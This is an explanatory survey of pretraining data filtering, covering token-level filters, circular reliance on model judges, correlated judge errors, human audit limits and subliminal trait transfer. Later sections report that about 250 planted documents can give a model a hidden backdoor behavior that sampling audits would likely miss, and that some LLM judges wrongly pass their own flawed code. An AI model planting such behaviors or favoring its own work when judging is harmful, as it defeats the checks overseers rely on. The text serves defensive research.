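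Anthropic's 2025 study, *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering*, used classifiers to find whole documents with undesired content. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite it and EleutherAI's work as evidence that such filtering can effectively suppress knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. A news report about Syria may have one sentence on how a disease spreads, and a document filter must delete or keep the whole report. Their models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

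The labels came from the internal activity of a language model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder separated this activity into thousands of features, and Claude models described each feature and decided which ones were medical. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. A smaller, 224-million-parameter model then learned to predict the labels.

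This copy had an F1 score of 89% on web text. A classifier for whole documents agreed more closely with its own labels, scoring 94%, but it made a worse filter because those labels were too coarse. After token filtering, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

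Rathi and Radford also measured the effect of labeling errors. Their best classifier disagreed with the labels on 11% of tokens. They made it worse by randomly reversing some of its decisions. Reversing 10%, for example, raises the error rate to

$$1 - (0.89 \times 0.9 + 0.11 \times 0.1) \approx 19\%.$$

Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, while further errors added less and less damage.

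A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to delete anything remotely suspicious. This removes nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that the models then did worse on everything, but that larger models could learn the other subjects well from what remained.

A classifier can also be more accurate than the teacher model that labeled its training data. Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier on top of a model with 13 million parameters and used its labels to train a much larger one. The larger classifier was more accurate than its teacher on tokens, probably because it learned the general pattern and not every mistake, but it was less accurate on whole documents. So a classifier that disagrees with its teacher isn't always wrong, though random mistakes should be easier to correct this way than a consistent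 preference for a certain style.

The criteria are still a problem here. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove text that gives a model medical ability, but they trained their classifier to recognize text about medicine. Some text may provide that ability without mentioning medicine, and better labels would not help the classifier catch it. They also note that knowledge with both good and bad uses is hard to filter well, since the same paper on how a virus spreads could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon.

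## The circularity problem: a judge of data must itself be trained on data

Developers filter web text because they don't trust it, but the models that do the filtering also learned from text, much of it from the web. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from Llama 3's ratings, Llama 3 learned from pages that passed a filter built with Llama 2's ratings, and before that somebody at Meta had to choose the training data for Llama 2. The worry can be set out as an argument:

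1. Trusted text is too scarce to train a large model, so a judge has to rate text of unknown quality.
2. A trained judge gets its standard from examples.
3. A person or another model chose those examples.
4. Therefore, a judge's approval of a document cannot certify more than the choice of examples supplied.

### How well the argument holds up

The claim that trusted text is scarce is hard to dispute, because old books and highly cited papers would fill only a small part of a modern training set. A developer can avoid this shortage only by settling for a smaller or more old-fashioned model, such as talkie.

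A quality classifier learns its standard from a reference set of examples. An LLM judge's standard also depends on examples, even though a developer writes its criteria, because the model applies words such as "coherent" and "educational" according to patterns it learned from its own training text. Two models can therefore apply the same criteria differently.

Better evidence against this claim comes from work on images. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, started with 11.5 million images and captions from the web, many of them mismatched, and used no trusted examples. They acknowledge that the problem is circular, because finding the mismatches takes a model that can tell whether a caption fits, and such a model has to learn from captions that fit. They trained a model on everything, kept the 30% of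 pairs it scored as the best matches, trained a new model from scratch on those, and repeated the process. Average scores on 38 tasks rose from 13.5 to 14.6, then 15.4, then 15.6. Filtering with a larger OpenAI model, which had learned from other data, gave 15.8.

This probably works because correct captions of dogs tend to mention dogs, while wrong captions vary. A model learns the repeated pattern first, and the mismatches then stand out. The standard came from regularities in the pool rather than from examples someone chose. However, a popular hoax is also a regularity, so the same method applied to prose might well keep the hoax and discard a lone correction.

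The gains also shrank quickly, and the last was within the variation between training runs. A single model trained on all the pairs for as long as the four rounds combined scored 18.4, so the filtering rounds were a poor use of computation. Nicolicioiu and colleagues therefore recommend a gentler method that keeps training one model and doubles the weight of the top-scoring pairs. It never deletes any pairs, so one that an early version of the model scored badly can still rise later. This matters especially for new subjects, since OpenAI's model did poorly on concepts that emerged after its training, such as Covid-19. With this method, accuracy on ImageNet, a test of recognizing photographs, rose from 9.0% to 9.6%, but the average over all tasks barely changed.

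Text filters nearly always learn from selected examples, and a model often makes the selection. The classifier that Emami Gohari and colleagues trained for GneissWeb is an extreme case, because two models from one company, Mistral, determined its examples of both good and bad text. One Mixtral model wrote nearly all the positive examples, and a larger Mixtral model picked the rest by rating web pages. All 200,000 negative examples were pages that the larger model rated low.

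Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "certify" means. The argument would be wrong if it meant that a judge can never improve a dataset. A judge can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, as Rathi and Radford found with medical text. Filtering can also improve benchmark scores, and a second round can improve them further.

Circularity means that a classifier's approval is not independent evidence that a text is correct. Suppose every medical text in its reference set recommends mercury for syphilis. The classifier may give a high score to another page recommending mercury, but that score is no reason to believe the advice. Training on more such texts would make the classifier more consistent, but no more correct about mercury.

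### Filtering until a model approves its own training data

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes turning the circle into a method. A developer trains a model on a corpus and has it score every document for harm against a written set of principles, called a constitution. The developer deletes the documents that score at or above a threshold $\tau$, trains a new model on the rest, and repeats:

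$$C_{n+1} = \{d \in C_n : \text{Score}(M_n, d) < \tau\}.$$

Here $M_n$ is the model trained on corpus $C_n$. Young hopes that a model trained on cleaner text will catch subtler harm, so the first round would remove slurs and later rounds would remove borderline cases. The process ends when a model gives a passing score to everything in its own training corpus, which Young then calls "self-consistent". The proposal is only theoretical, and Young asks developers with enough computing power to test it.

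Young proves that the process always ends, but this is trivial because any process that only deletes documents from a finite corpus must eventually stop, however it chooses them. Under the proof, the process could take as many rounds as there are documents, which for DCLM's pool would mean 200 billion training runs.

Self-consistency is also a weak property. An empty corpus is self-consistent because it contains no document that could fail. A corpus of propaganda is self-consistent if a model trained on it gives it passing scores. Young acknowledges that the method guarantees self-consistency but not agreement with human values, and that a vague constitution would produce a flawed corpus.

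Young also claims a limit on how much useful text the process can cost. Let $H$ be the harmful documents, $U$ the useful ones, and $B$ those that are both. If $S$ is the share of harmful documents removed and $K$ the share of useful documents kept, the theorem states that

$$K \ge 1 - S\,\frac{|B|}{|U|}.$$

This is false. Take 100 harmful and 100 useful documents, with 10 in both groups, and remove those 10. That removes 10% of the harmful documents, so the theorem promises that at least $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 99\%$ of the useful ones remain. In fact, 90% remain. The proof says it covers the worst case, but it assumes that the deleted documents include useful ones only in the average proportion. If a filter deletes nothing but harmful documents, the correct limit is

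$$K \ge 1 - \frac{\min(S|H|,\, |B|)}{|U|},$$

which gives 90% here. Real filters also delete harmless documents by mistake, and then neither limit holds. Deleting the whole corpus removes all the harm and keeps nothing useful, yet Young's theorem would promise that 90% of the useful text survives.

The most attractive claim is that repeated filtering reduces harm exponentially. If each round removes a share $p$ of the remaining harmful documents, a fraction $(1-p)^n$ of the original harmful documents is left after $n$ rounds. If each round removed half, 3.1% would remain after five rounds. Young points out that the judge doesn't have to improve for this to work.

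But each new judge does have to catch documents that the previous one missed. Running the same judge again with the same threshold would normally delete nothing. If all the models share a blind spot, some harmful documents survive every round. Let $v$ be the share of harmful documents that no judge can detect. The share left is then

$$v + (1-v)(1-p)^n.$$

If $v$ is 10% and each round removes half of the detectable documents that remain, 12.8% of the harmful documents are left after five rounds, about four times as many as Young's formula predicts. More than three-quarters of these are undetectable, so further rounds can never bring the total below 10%. If each round also wrongly removes 5% of the remaining good documents, 23% of the good documents are gone after five rounds.

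Young describes one likely source of undetectable harm. A chemistry textbook, a hardware catalog and a logistics tutorial might each be harmless but together help someone make a weapon. A judge that reads one document at a time would pass all three, and repeated filtering would make such combinations a larger share of the harm that remains.

It is also unclear whether cleaner training data would make a better judge. Young suspects that overtly harmful text would look strange to a model trained on clean text and so be easy to spot. That is plausible for slurs, but less so for a dangerous passage written like an ordinary biology paper. EleutherAI's filtered models scored close to chance on questions about biological weapons, so they might not recognize such a passage. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that one model got better at both its tasks and filtering as it trained for longer. But they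 cite earlier work comparing separately trained models, where skill at tasks did not predict skill at filtering.

Young also suggests a gentler version in which models compare pairs of documents. In each round, the developer multiplies each document's sampling weight by the share of comparisons it wins. This keeps borderline documents at first, but the effect compounds. If two documents start with equal weights and one always wins 60% of its comparisons while the other wins 40%, the first is about 58 times as likely to be sampled after ten rounds. A corpus reduced to one document would stay unchanged under this rule, as an empty corpus would under the original one.

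### How often judges make the same mistakes

The 10% blind spot was an invented figure, but there is good evidence that models share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. That sounds low, but it makes the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for $k$ equally correlated judges gives the same result:

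$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

At this correlation, any number of judges provides less information than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

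Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and using a different kind of architecture may not reverse it.

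Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper kind of model for scoring text against written criteria. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the cheaper models. Possible causes include similar training data, overly literal reading and unwritten conventions among the human raters, but the paper could not separate their effects. If unwritten conventions are a cause, some of the apparent errors reflect gaps in the criteria.

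None of these studies tested judges on web pages for pretraining, so we can't tell from them how large the blind spot is there. But their results make it unsafe to treat agreement between several models as independent confirmation.

### Whether judges favor text like their own

Judges may also favor particular kinds of text, including their own output. If a judge rates machine-written text too highly, filtering a recent crawl will raise the share of such text, and the next model will learn from it. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewriting test, described earlier, pages scored higher after a language model had rewritten them, which may be a sign of this bias.

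Most of the direct evidence comes from judges of chatbot answers and code. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could check, such as "no commas" or passing a particular test. For outputs that failed a requirement, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own work and the work of unrelated models. On programming problems, most judges wrongly passed their own code significantly more often. The gap was largest for GPT-5, whose rate was about 20 times as high for its own code. On simpler instructions, 11 of the 12 judges also wrongly passed their own work more often, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

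A majority vote among five judges from different companies reduced the bias without eliminating it. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

However, much of what looks like self-preference may be confusion. A model tends to give wrong answers to questions it finds hard, and it also judges answers to those questions poorly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies with an extra control. When a judge's own answer was wrong, they replaced it with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for the replacement.

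On average, the correction explained about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and roughly half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. Some judges still had a clear bias. On one set of open-ended questions, Google's Gemma 2 9B chose its own answer in 43.5% of the cases where that answer was worse, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction.

Self-preference is real, but probably much smaller than early studies suggested. Pombal and colleagues report that it persists when they control for difficulty, so errors on hard cases don't explain all of it. The cause matters less for data filtering than for ranking chatbots, because bad machine-written text does the same damage whether a filter passes it because it is hard to judge or because its style is familiar.

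### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Even if a judge makes no visible mistakes, its preferences may reach the next model in a less obvious way. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure:

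1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They deleted any output that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways.

In one experiment, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, even though no reader could have found a reference to wolves in the lists.

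Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It mostly vanished when they changed the standing instructions between training and testing, and it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA). But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it when training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found that the teacher and student don't have to be copies of the same model, although earlier results had suggested they do. They counted a run as a success if the student was more likely to name the target animal than every comparable student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

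| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible but usually weak. Tang and colleagues also traced part of the signal by replacing the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies as the first numbers in those lists. In the 160-million-parameter models, the random numbers retained 40% to 92% of the effect. Much of the trait was thus transmitted by how often each number appeared across the dataset, which cannot be seen in a single list.

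In these experiments the teacher wrote the data, whereas a filter only selects it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that selection can be enough. They used preference data, in which each prompt $p$ comes with a better answer $r^+$ and a worse answer $r^-$. Given an instruction $s$, such as to respond in Spanish, a model scores each pair by

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid s, p)}{P(r^- \mid s, p)} - \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid p)}{P(r^- \mid p)}.$$

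The score measures how much the instruction strengthens the model's preference for the better answer. If that answer is twice as likely as the other without the instruction and 2.2 times as likely with it, the score is $\log 1.1$, or about 0.1. One such pair would hardly affect a student, but thousands of small effects in the same direction can add up. Aden-Ali and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pairs from a dataset that contained no Spanish. A student trained on them responded in Spanish, and such effects also appeared in students from other model families.

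Syla and Li (2026) stress in their lecture notes on this work that each selected example can look harmless, so inspecting examples one at a time can miss the effect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses the same method to select pairs from ordinary existing datasets, including Stack Exchange, keeping as few as the top 5% of the pairs with positive scores.

This suggests a risk for data filtering but doesn't prove that the problem has occurred there. The score was designed to isolate one trait, while a quality filter's ratings depend on many things. The students were also fine-tuned on answer pairs, not pretrained on trillions of tokens. But when a filter keeps only 8% of a dataset, any consistent bias in the judge affects which 8% remains. If such a trait gets through, it may persist for a while. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of models in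 which each learned from the one before, and found that a trait decayed only slowly once it had reached the first student.

### Checks from outside the judge

A developer can avoid the circularity for a particular property by testing that property without relying on the judge. Most available checks still involve someone's choices, and they measure very different things.

| Check | What it measures | Who chose the standard |
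|---|---|---|
| Training run | a dataset's effect on benchmark scores | authors of the questions, and developers who picked the benchmarks |
| Proof checker | whether each step follows from the axioms | people who chose the axioms and wrote the formal statement |
| Program tests | whether code gives the expected output on certain inputs | authors of the tests |
| Trained critic | resemblance to good examples | whoever chose the examples |
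| Model confidence | how sure a model is of an answer | developers of the model, through its training data |
| Human review of a sample | readers' opinions of some documents | the readers, and whoever instructed them |

Training runs are the most general check, because they can show that a highly rated dataset makes models worse. They usually take too much computation to compare many reference sets. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a language model for users' own devices, describes a method that needs less. The developers first trained a one-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. To test a reference set, they trained this model on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the set, and compared it with a version trained only on the usual mixture. Each test took about 110 hours of processor time, compared with 1,200 for training a new model on 100 billion tokens.

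The developers used the sets that raised scores as positive examples for a fastText classifier. They argue that other projects rely too much on model ratings, which can be biased, or on experts' untested choices. Models trained on about 100 billion tokens averaged 42.3% accuracy on nine English benchmarks with FineWeb, 44.6% with FineWeb-Edu and 45.9% with the new selection. FineWeb-Edu lowered the score on five of the nine benchmarks, and the new selection on only one, by 0.15 points.

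Testing reference sets this way is better than trusting them because they look good. But language models still supplied many of the examples in the sets that passed, which included pages a model had rated highly and textbooks a model had written. In later rounds, the developers also trained the classifier on documents that its previous version had sorted. This partly restored the circularity, though they kept testing the results with training runs. The test also covers only the topics in the benchmarks, so a reference set full of advice to treat syphilis with mercury could pass if no question mentions syphilis.

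Proof checkers such as Lean test every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, so they reject a fluent but invalid proof no matter how a judge would rate it. However, they cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, or whether the theorem is worth learning.

Program tests are weaker, because code can pass them and still be wrong. A function that should return a number's absolute value but just returns its input would pass every test on positive numbers. Even so, tests can expose errors that judges miss. Pombal and colleagues could measure GPT-5's leniency toward its own code only because they had the results of 5,685 tests to check its verdicts against.

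Simple automatic checks can filter code almost as well as a large model. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) compares a linter, a program that checks code against fixed style rules, with ratings from Llama 3.3 70B. Filtering by Llama's ratings improved scores on a programming benchmark by less than one point over filtering with the linter. The developers decided the model was better used to rewrite the code. Llama's criteria were also mostly about style, such as readability and naming, so neither filter tested whether the code worked.

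Most web text has no equivalent of a compiler or a proof checker. No program can test whether the syphilis treatment in a medical textbook works, for example. Developers can use formal checks to build trustworthy collections of mathematics and code, but the fact that a collection passes these checks is not evidence that a model trained on it will judge history or medicine well.

Developers who generate training data face the same problem when they decide which outputs to keep. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods. Some developers train a critic to recognize good examples, or discard examples that a classifier easily identifies as fake. These methods measure resemblance, as quality classifiers do. Others keep only examples whose labels a strong model, or the generator itself, predicts with high confidence. When the generator filters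 its own output, the process is close to Young's loop, and the filter keeps confident mistakes. Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on their own confident labels drifted toward wrong ones.

The survey also describes studies in which developers trained filters on crowdworkers' ratings of generated text, which brings in judgment from outside the generator. But *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) warns that crowdworkers and other non-experts, like automated methods, make a significant number of mistakes, so a filter trained on their ratings may learn some of those mistakes.

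## How far human checking can go

If people replaced the trained judge and spent one minute on each document, checking DCLM's pool of 200 billion documents would take 3.3 billion hours, or about 1.7 million working years of 2,000 hours. The filtered set is much smaller, at 3.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 2.85 trillion words. At a typical reading speed of about 250 words a minute, reading it all would take about 95,000 working years, so a staff of 10,000 would need nine and a half years.

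These figures don't include time for looking anything up, and the time a check takes depends heavily on who does it. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, had 51 volunteers inspect samples from 205 collections of web text, each in a single language. An English speaker could check 100 well-formed English sentences in under two minutes, while a volunteer who did not know the language of a sample could need two hours of "detective work" for the same number.

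### What a sample can rule out

Developers can read a random sample instead. If a share $p$ of the documents is bad, the chance that $n$ random documents include no bad ones is $(1-p)^n$. With 3,000 documents and a share of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%. So a reader who finds nothing bad in 3,000 documents can be 95% confident that the bad share is below about 0.1%. In general, the limit is

$$p < 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

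This formula does not depend on the size of the pool, so fifty hours of reading is as informative about 200 billion documents as about a million. Sampling can therefore check even a huge pool for common problems with very little reading. But the formula limits only the share of documents with a problem, and a tiny share of a huge pool can still be a lot of documents.

| Documents read, none of them bad | Limit on the bad share | Bad documents that could remain in a billion | Reading time at a minute each |
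|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | 50 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 | 2.5 working years |
| 12 million | 0.000025% | 250 | 100 working years |

A few hundred malicious pages among a billion might harm a model, even though a million dull ones would do little harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments with documents planted in the training data to give a model a hidden behavior. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data. But in these experiments, about 250 planted documents were enough for every model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

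A developer would have to read about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of 250 planted in a billion. A sample of 3,000 has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of including one. The reader would also have to recognize it as planted, and the other 249 would remain. The experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens, and a billion documents of average length for DCLM's filtered set would have about 1.2 trillion, so it is uncertain whether 250 would be enough for an attack at that size. Still, a human audit of the final corpus, which Young proposes, would be good at finding common faults but would almost certainly miss an attack like this.

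Random samples of a whole collection can also miss serious problems in its smaller parts. More than 63% of a random sample from mC4, a web collection in about 100 languages, would come from its eight largest languages, where nearly all the text was fine. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 93% of mC4's sentences in the languages they checked were correct when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% when they were weighted equally. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian was in Twi, a language of Ghana.

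The volunteers found such problems by sampling at most 100 lines from each language. Of the 205 samples, 87 were less than half usable and 15 had no correct lines. By the formula above, finding no correct line in 100 puts the usable share below about 3%, so the volunteers didn't need to read more. They also didn't always need to know the language. In one collection, non-speakers who only had to tell correct lines from faulty ones agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on average.

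Developers can also divide a pool by source and age. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes an audit of 22 languages in which speakers read 50 documents per language from each of four such groups of crawls. Unnatural text was about half as common in Common Crawl's newer crawls, from 2017 to 2020, as in the other three groups, so a few thousand readings were enough to show which crawls to prefer. The newer crawls probably had less of it because Common Crawl began prioritizing well-connected sites in 2017, and these tend to have less spam.

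### How well raters agree

These calculations assume that readers can recognize a bad document, and for some faults they clearly can. In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes a later version of the same dataset, native or fluent speakers of 23 languages inspected an average of 348 documents per language. They found that between 66% and 75% of the documents labeled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian.

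Raters found it much harder to agree on which text was "unnatural". For Czech, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unnatural text was 24% to 30%, but one rater had marked 34% of the text as unnatural and another only 1%. The interval accounts only for chance in which documents were sampled, so reading more documents would narrow it without reducing the disagreement between the two raters.

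Li and colleagues measured agreement on the question that matters most to developers, whether a document belongs in a training set. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors, all unpaid, marked 499 random documents as good or bad. The documents had already passed simple rules and duplicate removal, but no classifier had scored them. Three people rated each one, and all three agreed on 281, or 56%. When three raters split two to one, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so the average agreement between two raters was

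$$0.56 + \frac{0.44}{3} \approx 71\%.$$

Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Suppose that every document has a right answer and that each rater independently finds it with the same probability. To produce 71% agreement, that probability has to be about 82%, since two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.824^2 + 0.176^2 \approx 0.71.$$

A majority vote of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time, a worthwhile gain for two extra readings. But raters who share a misconception will outvote the one who doesn't, and adding more raters won't help. The same problem arises with machine judges that make the same mistakes.

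Human raters can misunderstand a task or disagree about quality even when they have clear instructions. For *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had 15 people rate 511 English documents from 0 to 5 for educational value, using FineWeb-Edu's prompt as guidelines. Some raters misunderstood the task in a pilot despite having the guidelines, so the researchers added a training session. In the main study, three people rated each document, and at least two of them gave the same score for 78.5% of the documents, compared with 44% if the scores had been random. For 14% of the documents, the highest and lowest scores were still more than two points apart.

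Strong language models can agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a test in which six people labeled 1,150 documents by subject, type, depth of reasoning and education level. After a correction for chance agreement, each person agreed more with two language models than with the other people. The developers took this as support for testing their own labeling system against labels from language models.

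This result is less impressive than it sounds. In the example above, two raters agree on 71% of documents, but a judge who was always right would agree with each of them on 82%. Any judge that makes fewer careless mistakes than the raters will tend to agree with them more often than they agree with each other. A judge that has learned the raters' shared misconceptions will tend to do the same, and agreement figures don't show which kind a judge is.

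### Whether people can pick good training data

Li and colleagues then tested whether filters that match human ratings produce better training sets. They measured the match by ROC-AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used earlier to score detectors), which here is the chance that a filter ranks a document people called good above one they called bad. For each filter, they also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on roughly the top 15% of documents.

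The best and worst fastText filters matched human ratings about equally well, at around 73%, so this measure did not show which filter was better. AskLLM matched the ratings best, at around 82%, but the model trained on the data it selected scored only about 28.5 on the 22 benchmark tasks, while several fastText filters led to scores above 31.

Careless rating is unlikely to explain this. Random mistakes by raters pull every filter's figure toward 50%, the score for guessing, but they don't change which filter comes out ahead on average. Even on the 281 documents where all three raters agreed, there was no clear relationship between how well a filter matched people and how good the resulting model was. Filters that matched people better seemed to produce models that did slightly better on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, but worse on SQuAD, a reading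 comprehension test. Both trends were weak, and most other tasks showed none.

Li and colleagues suspect that people would choose too narrow a range of text. A rater judges one document at a time, but a document's value for training depends on what else is in the set. The noodle recipe that the instructions gave as an example of a good document is good on its own, but a training set with ten million recipes would gain little from another. ROC-AUC is also a limited measure here because it covers the whole ranking, while the models learned only from the top of it. A filter could therefore be good at rejecting junk and still choose badly among the best pages.

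This study offers little support for the opposite conclusion, that AskLLM found the text people value and the benchmarks failed to measure the benefit. Benchmarks do miss a lot, such as whether a model writes well or gives sensible advice. But the researchers asked raters which documents would be useful for training a language model, not which ones they valued, and gave them a list of the benchmark tasks to review. The raters were therefore partly trying to predict benchmark performance, and their ratings were a poor predictor of it.

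The reply is partly right, though. The instructions also told raters to consider requests such as writing a poem or answering an email, and to watch for vulgar language and personal information. Performance on the 22 tasks depends little on these criteria, so they may account for some of the mismatch. A direct test would be to train models on AskLLM's selection and on fastText's, then have people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

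The study also didn't test whether people can recognize false or dangerous text, since the instructions didn't ask anyone to check facts. A physician who rejects the 1910 textbook's advice on mercury is right regardless of how the textbook affects benchmark scores. Human judgment is still the best available standard for truth and harm in most kinds of text, but a training run is a better test of whether text is useful for training.

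### Getting more from each judgment

Since people can rate only a few thousand documents, developers look for ways to apply each rating to many more. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CritiQ*, started with only 25 to 30 pairs of documents in each of three areas: code, mathematics and logical reasoning. People had marked the better document in each pair. The method then has four steps:

1. A language model suggests criteria for good data, drawing on a list of 342 that another model extracted from research papers.
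2. A second, cheaper model judges the pairs by each criterion separately. Criteria that often disagree with the human choices are dropped, and the first model rewrites the middling ones.
3. The cheaper model uses the surviving criteria to judge 25,000 new pairs, with each criterion casting one vote.
4. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters learns from those votes to score single documents.

The small model chose the same document as people in about 90% of test pairs, compared with 76% for a language model without any criteria. Guo and colleagues then further trained a 3-billion-parameter model on documents chosen with these scores. It averaged 53.9% on two programming benchmarks, compared with 44.2% after further training on randomly chosen code. The gains were smaller in mathematics (26.0% against 22.2%) and logic (34.4% against 30.1%).

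Thirty pairs are very few for choosing among hundreds of criteria. A criterion for mathematics had to agree with people on at least 70% of the pairs to be kept. One that chose at random would pass about 2% of the time, so several of 342 could pass by luck. The results on separate test pairs suggest that luck was not a serious problem, but those pairs were the easier ones, because the researchers kept only pairs on which all three raters agreed.

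The human contribution also went beyond the 30 pairs, because the raters were authors on the paper and followed detailed guidelines on what good code, mathematics and reasoning look like. The comparison did not include a method that simply gave those guidelines to a language model, which might have worked nearly as well. Guo and colleagues did not test general web text, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to guide raters on it.

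Ali and colleagues used human ratings to choose machine judges rather than to train them. They machine-translated their 511 human-rated documents into 35 European languages and assumed that each translation deserved the same score as the original. They tested a range of language models on the translations and had the best three rate 14 million web documents. They then trained three small models on those ratings and kept a document if all three scored it highly enough. They compared this method with the rule-based filter of FineWeb2, a web dataset in more than a thousand languages. The stricter of two settings kept 16% less text and raised the average benchmark result by 7%, while the looser one kept 5% more text and raised it by almost 5%.

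Ali and colleagues used 1,533 human ratings to help filter text in 35 languages, but nobody had rated a document originally written in any of them. They say they used translations because rating documents by hand in every language was not feasible. A translated English web page is unlikely to contain Maltese slang or a Basque school's way of explaining fractions, so the test cannot measure how well the judges handle such text.

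A person can also judge whole websites instead of single pages. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes an audit of roughly 140,000 documents labeled as Yiddish in mC4. The researchers assessed hundreds of web domains and a sample of pages by hand, and ran a second language detector on all the documents. Only 42.2% of the documents were good Yiddish from confirmed native sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew.

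In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had a language model propose what to check. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 access to a database of FineWeb2's 26.5 million Slovak documents and asked it to find systematic defects. The model could count and group documents freely but read at most 300 per run. It had to express each finding as a rule that a computer could apply without a language model, such as a list of suspicious hosts. A native speaker then labeled 255 documents without knowing which rule, if any, had selected them.

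The labels supported six of the seven rules. The seventh was meant to catch machine-translated pages, but only 7% of the documents it selected were defective, about the same as in a random sample. The most productive rule found 1.4 million pages from a machine-generated content farm on a free hosting service. These pages made up 5.3% of the documents and had passed all of FineWeb2's filters.

In most of these projects the raters were volunteers, colleagues or the researchers themselves, so there is no price for their time, but the machine costs are clearer. Each of the three Slovak runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84, and applying all the rules to the whole collection takes under a second. Having the same model label every document would cost between $12,000 and $90,000, depending on overhead, and the cost would recur with each new crawl. Šuppa and colleagues did slightly better with a simpler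 method, in which they showed the model 300 documents whose language the original detector had been unsure of. This cost $1.03 and led to four confirmed rules, more than any of the longer runs.

When one judgment covers so many documents, even a small error affects many of them. The native speaker labeled only 19 pages from the content farm and found 14 of them defective. Deleting the whole farm might therefore remove about 370,000 acceptable pages, but with so few labels the number could be from 170,000 to 690,000. The labels also cannot show how much bad Slovak text the rules missed.

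## How strict a filter should be as computing power grows

Deleting an acceptable page does almost no harm when a developer has more text than it has the computing power to train on. As that power grows, the filtered text runs out sooner, and the developer must either repeat it or loosen the filter. For example, a training run of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3's, would go through DCLM's filtered set about four times.

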